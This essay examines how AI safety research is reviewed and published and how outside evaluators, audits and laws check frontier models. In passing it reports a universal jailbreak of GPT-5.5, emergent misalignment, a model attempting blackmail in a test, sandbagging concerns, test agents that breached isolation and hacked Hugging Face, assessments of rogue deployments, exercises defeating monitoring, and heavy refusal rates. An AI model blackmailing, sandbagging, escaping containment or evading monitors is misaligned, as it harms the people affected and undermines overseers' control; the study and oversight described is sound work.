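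A model could search every submission for withdrawn datasets or undisclosed attacks, so screening would depend less on which referee reads the paper. It would be harder to trust a model's judgment of whether a method is too dangerous to publish. Jessica similarly distinguishes checking for fake citations, which is fairly uncontroversial, from using automated signals to judge scientific quality. Authors learn to satisfy whatever check a venue uses, and they could learn to describe a risky method in harmless terms. Wilder worries that if everyone relies on a few models, research will converge on the kinds of work those models rate highly. He values the randomness of human review because it lets unusual ideas through, although it presumably lets some harmful ones through too.

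### The case for screening anyway

Supporters can reply that rejections are a poor measure of success. A researcher who knows that a conference will ask about consent may obtain it before starting, and one who expects an ethics review may drop a bad project. Neither case appears in the conference's figures. Jack Poulson, the founder of an industry watchdog, saw value in simply getting people to think about the consequences of their work, according to a 2020 news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

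In the University of Washington's *Ethics Review Assignment*, students read the NeurIPS guidelines and review a published machine-learning paper as if they were ethics reviewers. Students who learn to look for harm might later choose different projects, long before a referee could intervene. That is a reasonable hope, but teaching people to write ethics reviews is not evidence that they do safer research. Any changes in habits will probably be small, given the responses to the 2020 impact statement and the modest effects of reproducibility checklists.

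There is better evidence that screening improves some of the papers it reaches. NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers in 2021, and all eight changed before publication. Some authors said the ethics reviews had helped. Authors replied to 31% of the reviews, and others may have revised their papers without replying.

Screening is most useful when a referee can recognise the problem from the manuscript and the author can fix it in a few weeks. For example, before a conference accepts a paper describing an attack on a product in use, it can ask for proof that the authors have told the manufacturer. The referee does not have to predict how criminals will use the research. If the authors have not already posted the attack online, the manufacturer also gets a chance to repair the product.

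## Should AI safety research be peer reviewed and published in full?

Conferences and journals can screen only what researchers send them, and much AI safety research first appears on forums, preprint servers and company websites. Formal review could catch errors that readers of those outlets miss. Secrecy is harder to justify for safety methods than for models, because a method one developer keeps secret can't make anyone else's system safer. The main exceptions are research that would also make models more capable and research that explains how to defeat a safeguard still in use.

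### Where safety research appears

Much of the field works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) reports that alignment researchers communicate through preprints, conference papers and talks, and to a large extent through the Alignment Forum, a curated website. The forum's founders chose this format in 2018. The reference entry *AI Alignment Forum* quotes them as saying that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or journal, but that a forum could now offer faster and more comprehensive peer review.

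Companies often post safety research on their own websites. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. OpenAlex, a large database of scholarly work, contained none of Anthropic's papers, so the team had to collect them from the company's website. Other researchers had evidently found them anyway, since Anthropic's work on generative AI, including its safety research, averaged 131 citations per paper, compared with 22 for the universities.

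### What informal publication does well and badly

A researcher can post an idea on a forum the day it is ready, and anyone can read the objections underneath. Researchers can also post work there that is hard to publish at conferences. A commenter on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, an earlier proposal on the Alignment Forum, gave two examples of research that was very hard to publish elsewhere. One was logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The other was debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a question they couldn't answer alone.

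But few posts get a careful reading. According to the proposal, researchers who know the subject give their most detailed criticism in private Google documents. Newcomers without contacts may get none. Universities also give little credit for reviewing or publishing informally, so academics have less reason to take part. And the forum favours a certain style of research, so anyone who reads only the forum will miss relevant work from university groups.

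Formal review does not reliably provide better comments. One physicist responded to the proposal by saying that referees had once found a typo in an equation and had otherwise offered nothing useful. Another commenter distinguished quality control, the main job of referees, from suggestions that help an author develop an idea. Forums and private conversations are often better for getting suggestions, but readers who can't check a proof need quality control.

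### A journal for alignment research

The Alignment Journal is a new attempt to combine the speed of a forum with expert review. By early September 2026 it had appointed its editors and begun inviting papers from selected authors, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel are its managing editors, and a board of eight senior editors makes the scholarly decisions.

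Its founders argue that no existing venue suits the field. In their view, traditional journals are slow and unfamiliar with alignment research, while machine-learning conferences rush their referees and favour short-term gains in performance. Workshops filter papers poorly and do little for an academic career. Forums are fast, but only the most popular work is likely to get expert scrutiny.

The Alignment Journal plans to pay referees, typically between $500 and $2,000 per paper. One proposed formula is:

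payment = *q* × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for writing a public summary

Here *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one. A review is early if it arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early by the referee who also writes the summary, would earn $1,500.

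The founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. A small journal with philanthropic funding can afford that, but the same average for the 9,122 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2021 would have cost about $27 million.

The public summary, or "reviewer abstract", is the more original idea. One referee explains what the paper contributes, who should read it and what its weaknesses are, and the journal publishes this alongside the authors' abstract. The discussion between authors and referees stays confidential, which the founders hope will make it more honest. Readers would learn much more than they do from acceptance alone, without having to follow a long argument.

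Authors who object to the summary can ask for changes and, if they don't get them, withdraw the paper. This protects them from an unfair referee, but it may also keep the most damaging summaries from ever appearing. The journal intends to list papers under review on its website, so readers may at least notice when one disappears.

The organisers tried a version of this for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at a cost of about $850 per paper. Referees sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors afterwards. The summaries caused little conflict. These results are encouraging, but when the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid the referees or asked for their views on it.

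Paying referees might lead editors to reward their friends, and some government employees and foreign students cannot accept the money. The journal therefore lets referees direct their fee to a charity, which the founders admit is a weaker incentive.

### Objections to a separate journal

Most objections to the earlier proposal also apply to the new journal. A paper in an obscure journal does little for an academic's career, and a specialist venue could isolate safety researchers from the rest of AI. One commenter had heard colleagues dismiss papers because they appeared in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. Another thought mainstream conferences were becoming more receptive, so safety researchers would do better to keep submitting there and become referees.

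The new journal addresses some of these concerns. It requires authors to post a preprint, so review need not delay access to the work. It also accepts substantially expanded versions of conference papers, so authors can use both venues. Prestige is harder to establish. The advisory board includes Paul Christiano, who developed a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Well-known advisers may attract early submissions, but the journal's reputation will depend on the papers it accepts.

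The journal's scope is also narrower than its name suggests. A paper must make a claim that would still matter if the model or dataset it studied disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. The editors expect to reject new benchmarks and most tests of a model's abilities without review, and are unlikely to consider work on governance or society. They welcome negative results and rigorous studies of misalignment in leading models. The journal may therefore help theorists a good deal, but most evidence about the safety of a particular product will have to be reviewed elsewhere.

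### A safety result in *Nature*

General journals can also publish safety research. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues posted a preprint on what they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes gave disturbing answers, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect largely vanished when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

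ICML accepted the work in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. The journal version reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases and brings together later studies by other groups. Both additions are useful, but they may be due more to 11 months of further research than to the referees. The preprint already included the central finding and the test with legitimate requests.

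Other researchers had also examined the finding long before *Nature* published it. OpenAI, for example, released its own study of the cause in June 2025. Peer review improved the written account of this result and brought it to scientists outside the field, but safety researchers did not need to wait for the review. The R1 paper gained more from review, since its preprint had no safety report.

### Reasons to withhold safety research

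Some safety research also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer. Researchers intended it as an alignment technique, but it also turned language models into popular chatbots, which brought in money for further development. A commenter raised the same concern about research on supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, since better supervision can also produce a more capable model.

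A company may also have good reason to withhold a working attack on a released model. The post mentions two less familiar arguments for withholding research. Early findings can cause a false alarm that makes people less willing to believe the next warning, and future models may learn from papers about misbehaving AI that they are expected to misbehave. Alex Turner, who named the second effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", does not think people should stop publishing pessimistic views, and doubts that doing so would matter when models train on trillions of words.

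The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, tried secrecy earlier than most. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. He worried that the work might help others build more powerful AI. He also wanted researchers to follow ideas without stopping to ask whether each one was safe to share.

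In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research programme behind this policy had largely failed and its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. By 2024 the institute had turned mainly to policy work and public communication. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since alignment is difficult and much published research fails too. But outsiders could not point out mistakes during the work, and afterwards they could learn little from it about which approaches to avoid. They also cannot confirm whether secrecy kept a dangerous idea from spreading.

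### Safety research that stays inside companies

Unlike MIRI, which had no product to protect, a company that sells AI has commercial and reputational reasons for secrecy. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this secrecy "safety hoarding". Customers may prefer the only supplier with a reliable safeguard, and a company that can already meet a future regulation will have an advantage over its rivals. A company might also hide an effective safety method it considers too expensive, because critics would ask why it was not using it.

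Labs also have more innocent reasons for not publishing safety work. Writing a good paper takes time that staff could spend on the next model, and many practical improvements seem too small to publish. According to the post, such reasons probably account for most unpublished safety work.

The post's evidence about companies comes mainly from current and former employees, some of them anonymous, and they do not all agree:

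- At **OpenAI**, Calvin French-Owen wrote after leaving in 2025 that most safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company published most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, but he allowed that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks.
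- At **Google DeepMind**, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers said it had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.
- At **Anthropic**, one researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at some commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. Another later described researchers as generally free to publish if they thought the result was worth the effort.

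French-Owen and Gao may both be right, because French-Owen was describing all safety work, including protection against abuse and hate speech, while Gao was describing only research on existential risk. These accounts show that companies hold some safety research back, but not how much of it would have helped anyone else.

Withholding safety research could do a lot of harm. If one company finds a cheap way to stop a model from deceiving its users and keeps the method secret, its competitors will release models without it and may spend months looking for it. Outside researchers have to guess which problems companies are already working on, and may neglect an important one because they assume a company is working on it.

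A competitor can still hire people to adapt a published safety method, and they would start from a better position than if the method were secret. Secrecy might force each company to build its own safety team and so understand its safeguards better, but that is a weak reason to withhold a method that works. Careless companies are also the least likely to repeat the research on their own.

Self-driving cars offer a partial comparison. The post cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) in which people working on these cars described safety data as a competitive asset. Companies were reluctant to share crash records, while several drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting much the same data. The researchers suggested that companies should share knowledge essential to safety but could keep design details private. Separating the two is harder for AI because one training method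 can affect both safety and performance.

Companies can also share work without publishing it. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. This could suit a working attack, which developers need to know about but the public mostly does not. But the published description includes nothing about sharing solutions and little about enforcement. The agreement also leaves out universities and any developer that hasn't signed.

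### What company researchers study

Strauss and colleagues studied which subjects reach publication, using a sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

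Many papers had authors at several institutions, so the team divided the credit. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI as a whole and companies produced 1,527. Company safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

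The team then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks in everyday use. Each share in the table is the team's count of matching papers from a group, divided by that group's total number of papers on generative AI.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share of university output | Share of company output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
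| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of deployed systems. The paper counts support this best for medicine and misinformation, to which universities devoted between two and three times as large a share of their output as companies did. Both groups gave about equally little attention to behaviour, disclosure and copyright. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to accuracy than universities did, which is unsurprising because customers notice when a chatbot invents facts.

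None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, although families were already suing the chatbot company Character.ai over harm to teenagers. Only four papers in the database examined the moderation and filtering systems that companies put around their models. DeepSeek's results showed that such a filter can matter more to a product's safety than the model's training.

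The method probably misses some relevant work. A paper on loneliness among chatbot users would not count if its abstract used none of the chosen words, and the sample excludes the safety tests in system cards. The citation totals are even less reliable, because the database apparently lacked an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, while the OpenAI papers it did contain had 17,709 in total. The counts also include only published work, so a company that studies a risk privately looks the same as one that ignores it.

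Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a belief among safety researchers that the greatest danger comes from powerful future models. That belief could lead a researcher to study alignment instead of medical errors without any pressure from an employer. Peer review would do little to shift research toward the neglected subjects, because referees judge the papers they receive and the Alignment Journal does not plan to focus on most of those subjects.

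### When only the developer can study the model

To fill these gaps, researchers would need companies' records of what users ask, how a model responds and which failures customers report. Without them, outsiders rely on press reports, small collections of shared conversations and their own tests. A university that wants better access often has to sign an agreement not to publish anything without the company's approval.

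The people with the best evidence about a leading model may therefore own shares in the company that sells it. They can still do honest work. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its own model had attempted blackmail in a test, and its staff have published research on models that flatter users. A reader of the forum post complained that the press vilified Anthropic for the blackmail result when other companies published nothing similar. If so, a manager at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish.

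A conflict of interest does the most damage before anyone writes a paper. An employee can choose a convenient test, or drop a project that was going badly, without making a false statement. Referees cannot ask about unfavourable results they do not know about. Declaring the authors' employer and shareholdings helps readers judge the paper but does not reveal those choices. Companies could reduce the problem by registering important safety tests with an outside body before running them and then reporting every result.

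Independent referees may be hard to find too. Tsimerman works for OpenAI as well as the University of Toronto, and Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor at the Alignment Journal, leads a team at Google DeepMind. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove many of the people who understand the research. The journal can instead assign a company's paper to editors and referees who work elsewhere, and it plans to let an adviser hear complaints against its editors.

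Wider access to models and data on their use would help more than stricter rules for referees. Betley and his colleagues could study emergent misalignment from outside because OpenAI let paying customers fine-tune GPT-4o, and they could not have done this with a model available only to its developer. Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access to data on real use, in which verified academics see limited samples with privacy protections and accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements. Companies would probably need some legal protection before they agreed, since the records could expose them to lawsuits.

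## What must be checked outside academic review?

A paper describes particular versions of a model at a particular time. Referees can judge whether the tests support the conclusions, but not whether the version a company launches next week is safe, or whether its safeguards will still work after users have attacked them for six months. Referees also rarely see models that companies use only for their own research. Other checks can address these questions, but they differ in who sees the evidence, who decides what to publish and who can stop a release.

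| Check | Question it helps to answer | Who sees the evidence | Who controls publication | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Is this version safe to release? | The developer and any testers it invites | The developer | The developer |
| Third-party evaluation | Do the developer's safety claims survive outside testing? | The evaluator, within agreed limits | The evaluator or the developer, depending on the contract | The developer |
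| Incident report | Why did a safeguard fail? | The developer, and sometimes investigators or a regulator | Usually the developer | The developer, or a regulator with the power to intervene |
| Audit | Does the company keep following its own safety rules? | The auditor, usually in confidence | Depends on the contract or the law | The developer, unless a law makes release depend on the audit |
| Legal disclosure | Has the company reported serious risks? | A regulator, the public or both | The law sets a minimum | A regulator, if the law allows it |

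### Testing the version that people will use

Companies publish system cards at about the time they release a model, but they can change the model's safeguards after outsiders have tested them. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. Its experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on many different requests.

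OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that external testers it had recruited confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not properly test that version itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. The outside test was still useful because OpenAI learned about a serious weakness, but AISI had no power to delay the launch until it had checked the fix.

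Even a test of the final version goes out of date, because users find new jailbreaks and developers adjust their filters and connect models to new tools. A system card that nobody updates therefore becomes weaker evidence over time, even if every result in it was correct.

### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test each model before and after adding safeguards and report both results, because either result alone can mislead.

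Testing a model without its safeguards measures what someone could do after bypassing them, but it can make a well-protected service look more dangerous than it is for ordinary users. Testing with safeguards in place is closer to what those users will experience, but it cannot distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one that has it and usually refuses to use it.

Suppose two companies test their models on the same dangerous questions. (The numbers are invented.) The share of harmful answers that reach the user is:

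harmful answers = share the model can answer × (1 − share the safeguards block)

Model A can give harmful answers to 80% of the questions in a test, but its safeguards block 95% of those answers. Model B can give harmful answers to only 4% and has no safeguards. Both models therefore produce harmful answers to 4% of the questions and look equally safe when tested with any safeguards in place. If someone steals Model A's weights and removes its safeguards, that copy will give harmful answers to 80% of the questions, while a stolen copy of Model B will still do so for only 4%.

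DeepSeek-R1 had a similar gap in safety with and without the company's filter. R1 had already had some safety training, so even the unfiltered results don't show how the model behaves without any safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues found that leading companies rarely tested both versions, used inconsistent methods, and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy. They want the law to require companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies. This would let officials see a model's full abilities without telling criminals which model is most worth stealing.

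### What evaluators need to see

A test run before safeguards are added can also understate the danger if the model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, warned that its early tests of OpenAI's o3 could not rule out sandbagging and that it had limited information about the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, cites this warning to argue that regulators need access to weights and infrastructure, because testing through an API can miss some serious risks.

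An evaluator with too little time or information may miss a dangerous ability, or may overestimate one because they cannot see the safeguards around the model. Better access can correct both mistakes. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, states that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, provide an independent method, or add expertise the company lacks. But it recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the Forum's members.

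Some evaluators review the developer's argument instead of building their own. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report. A reviewer with this access can find gaps in the company's reasoning, but the company has chosen most of the evidence. An evaluator who can run new tests on the model has a better chance of finding something the company missed.

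### The dispute over evaluators' publications

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October.

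The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take trade secrets to competitors. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one laboratory at a time. The concern is legitimate, but the details a company wants to protect may also explain why its model is dangerous. The ban would also make it harder for evaluators to compare companies.

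Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek approval of the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Evaluators' independence under such terms depends on how broadly a company defines "confidential".

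Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies could use evaluators' need for access as leverage over what they report. In September, evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter, calling for independent control of findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

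Outside researchers had raised the problem of legal protection before. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a March 2024 letter in which over 350 signatories asked for a safe harbour like the one that people who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish good-faith research, and it protects people who test public models without an invitation. The 2026 letter also covered evaluators inside a company.

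Later in October, Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic said it was developing three tiers:

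| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may publicly challenge |
| 3, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR can challenge a redaction but cannot reveal the hidden text, so readers will know about a dispute but be unable to judge it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Prior approval makes more sense for that subject than for most, because a careless detail could help an attacker, but it also lets Anthropic block criticism that contains no dangerous detail. None of the terms Reuters describes lets an evaluator stop a release.

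### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The test was supposed to keep the agents isolated. About 1,200 of them communicated with one another, and roughly 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not know this was happening (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

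On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published a 91-page report on the agents' behaviour. The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its account, and METR neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked its claims.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the records came from 7 July or later. The parties agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they were trying to do, and whether they concealed their actions. They left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how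 well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate, so the report contains no independent assessment of whether OpenAI can prevent a repetition.

The investigators got more access after they complained about gaps in the data. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but made three visits totalling six days. At first, they had about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, they received a broader set that brought the total to about 1,300, which they estimated covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

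The investigators could not query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that even its own researchers could not use it. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR warns that the analysis agents made errors and often described the attackers' conduct too charitably, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models.

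OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

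They also admitted that concern for future investigations influenced their drafting and editing, because developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents if the report was too harsh. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI's cooperation. The admission makes the report more trustworthy about its own limits, but it also means readers cannot treat a mild tone as evidence that the problem was mild.

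A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter called for investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. If companies refused, the commenter wanted a law requiring them to grant this access after sufficiently serious incidents. Investigators would then no longer need an invitation, so they would lose their main reason to be gentle.

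### Models that stay inside the company

The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A review before public launch might never have covered it. Models that companies use internally may also be more capable than the ones they sell. Business Today says this gap is large at both OpenAI and Anthropic, citing an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

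METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to become easier for agents in the following months.

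The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could have withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor important to its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commented that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need the evaluation.

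The terms make the report better evidence about the industry than about any one company. They also conflict with Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends being as transparent as possible by default and giving readers enough information to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. METR explained the limits, but a silent withdrawal would have concealed one of them.

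Repeated audits and attempts to defeat a company's monitoring are better suited to checking whether safeguards continue to work, which one assessment cannot establish. METR lists two such exercises, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October. Each lasted three weeks and found new vulnerabilities in the systems the company used to monitor its own agents. Both companies presumably had reason to trust those systems before outsiders attacked them, which is a strong reason to test monitoring regularly.

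### Reviews by rival laboratories

Competing AI companies have many of the skills and computers that outside evaluators lack. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some of the filters around the models so that the tests could measure the models' underlying behaviour, and published the findings on the same day in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly their willingness to help with misuse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that OpenAI found Anthropic's Claude 4 models good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less good at resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models also refused up to 70% of questions when they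 were uncertain, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and invented more facts.

It is encouraging that neither company used the tests just to praise itself. But the tests covered models that were already public, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that both companies described the scenarios as artificial, and that Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests, but a system of mutual review would be fragile if a commercial dispute could end it.

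In July 2026, Elon Musk, who owns a large stake in the AI company xAI, proposed that models be reviewed earlier, before release. Leading companies would give one another access to new models for a week or two and hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety. The government would step in only if a company raised a problem and the developer was not dealing with it. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum do not share unreleased models with one another. xAI is not a member of the forum.

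Musk's plan would improve on the 2025 tests by finding problems before a model is released to the public. Even a short review can find problems, as when AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours. But finding no problems in two weeks would be weak evidence that none exist, and models used only inside a company would not be reviewed at all.

The reviewers would also have mixed motives. A competitor has a reason to look hard for faults, but might exaggerate them to delay a rival's launch or use the review to study the rival's product. Companies that review one another repeatedly might tacitly agree to go easy on each other. Musk argued that officials lack the technical understanding to judge new models, but AISI's work on GPT-5.5 suggests that a government body can acquire that understanding.

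### What the law requires

Several laws now require disclosure about the most advanced models. Their main demands are:

| Rules | What developers must disclose | Who receives it | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, technical documentation on request, and a summary of the training data | The European Commission's AI Office; the training-data summary is public | August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from August 2026 |
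| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | The framework and model reports are public; the rest goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | The framework is public; incident reports go to the state | January 2027 |
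| White House accord | Nothing that a court can enforce | Not specified | Companies signed it in September 2026 |

The EU's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Under Article 55, their developers must test them with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Libnanews' *AI* summarises these duties and the accompanying code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the law. The code calls for appropriate access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice.

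The EU also has the strongest power to act. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so a dangerous one could reach the public before the Commission acts, and an order to withdraw it could not recall published weights. The rules mainly cover models that companies place on the European market, and may not cover one that a company uses only for research.

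California deals with internal models more directly. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries. Large developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law does not let officials block a release solely because a disclosed risk is too high.

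Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in late September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the one-page text does not explain how evaluators should work. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding". In June, he had signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government examine unreleased models. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to officials that month, but said it did not expect such previews to become standard.

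In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body that would set industry-wide standards for containing AI systems and would register and publish serious incidents. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, declined to sign because he attributed recent incidents mainly to engineering errors. His objection concerns how dangerous the incidents were. It is not a strong argument against keeping a register, because engineers also learn from records of ordinary failures.

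### Disclosure without the power to intervene

Most of these checks leave the final decision to the developer. AISI could report a jailbreak but could not postpone GPT-5.5, and METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's models but cannot block their release. A California official who reads an alarming summary of internal risks has limited options unless the developer has also broken a law. More complete disclosure would better inform evaluators and officials, but it would not give them more authority.

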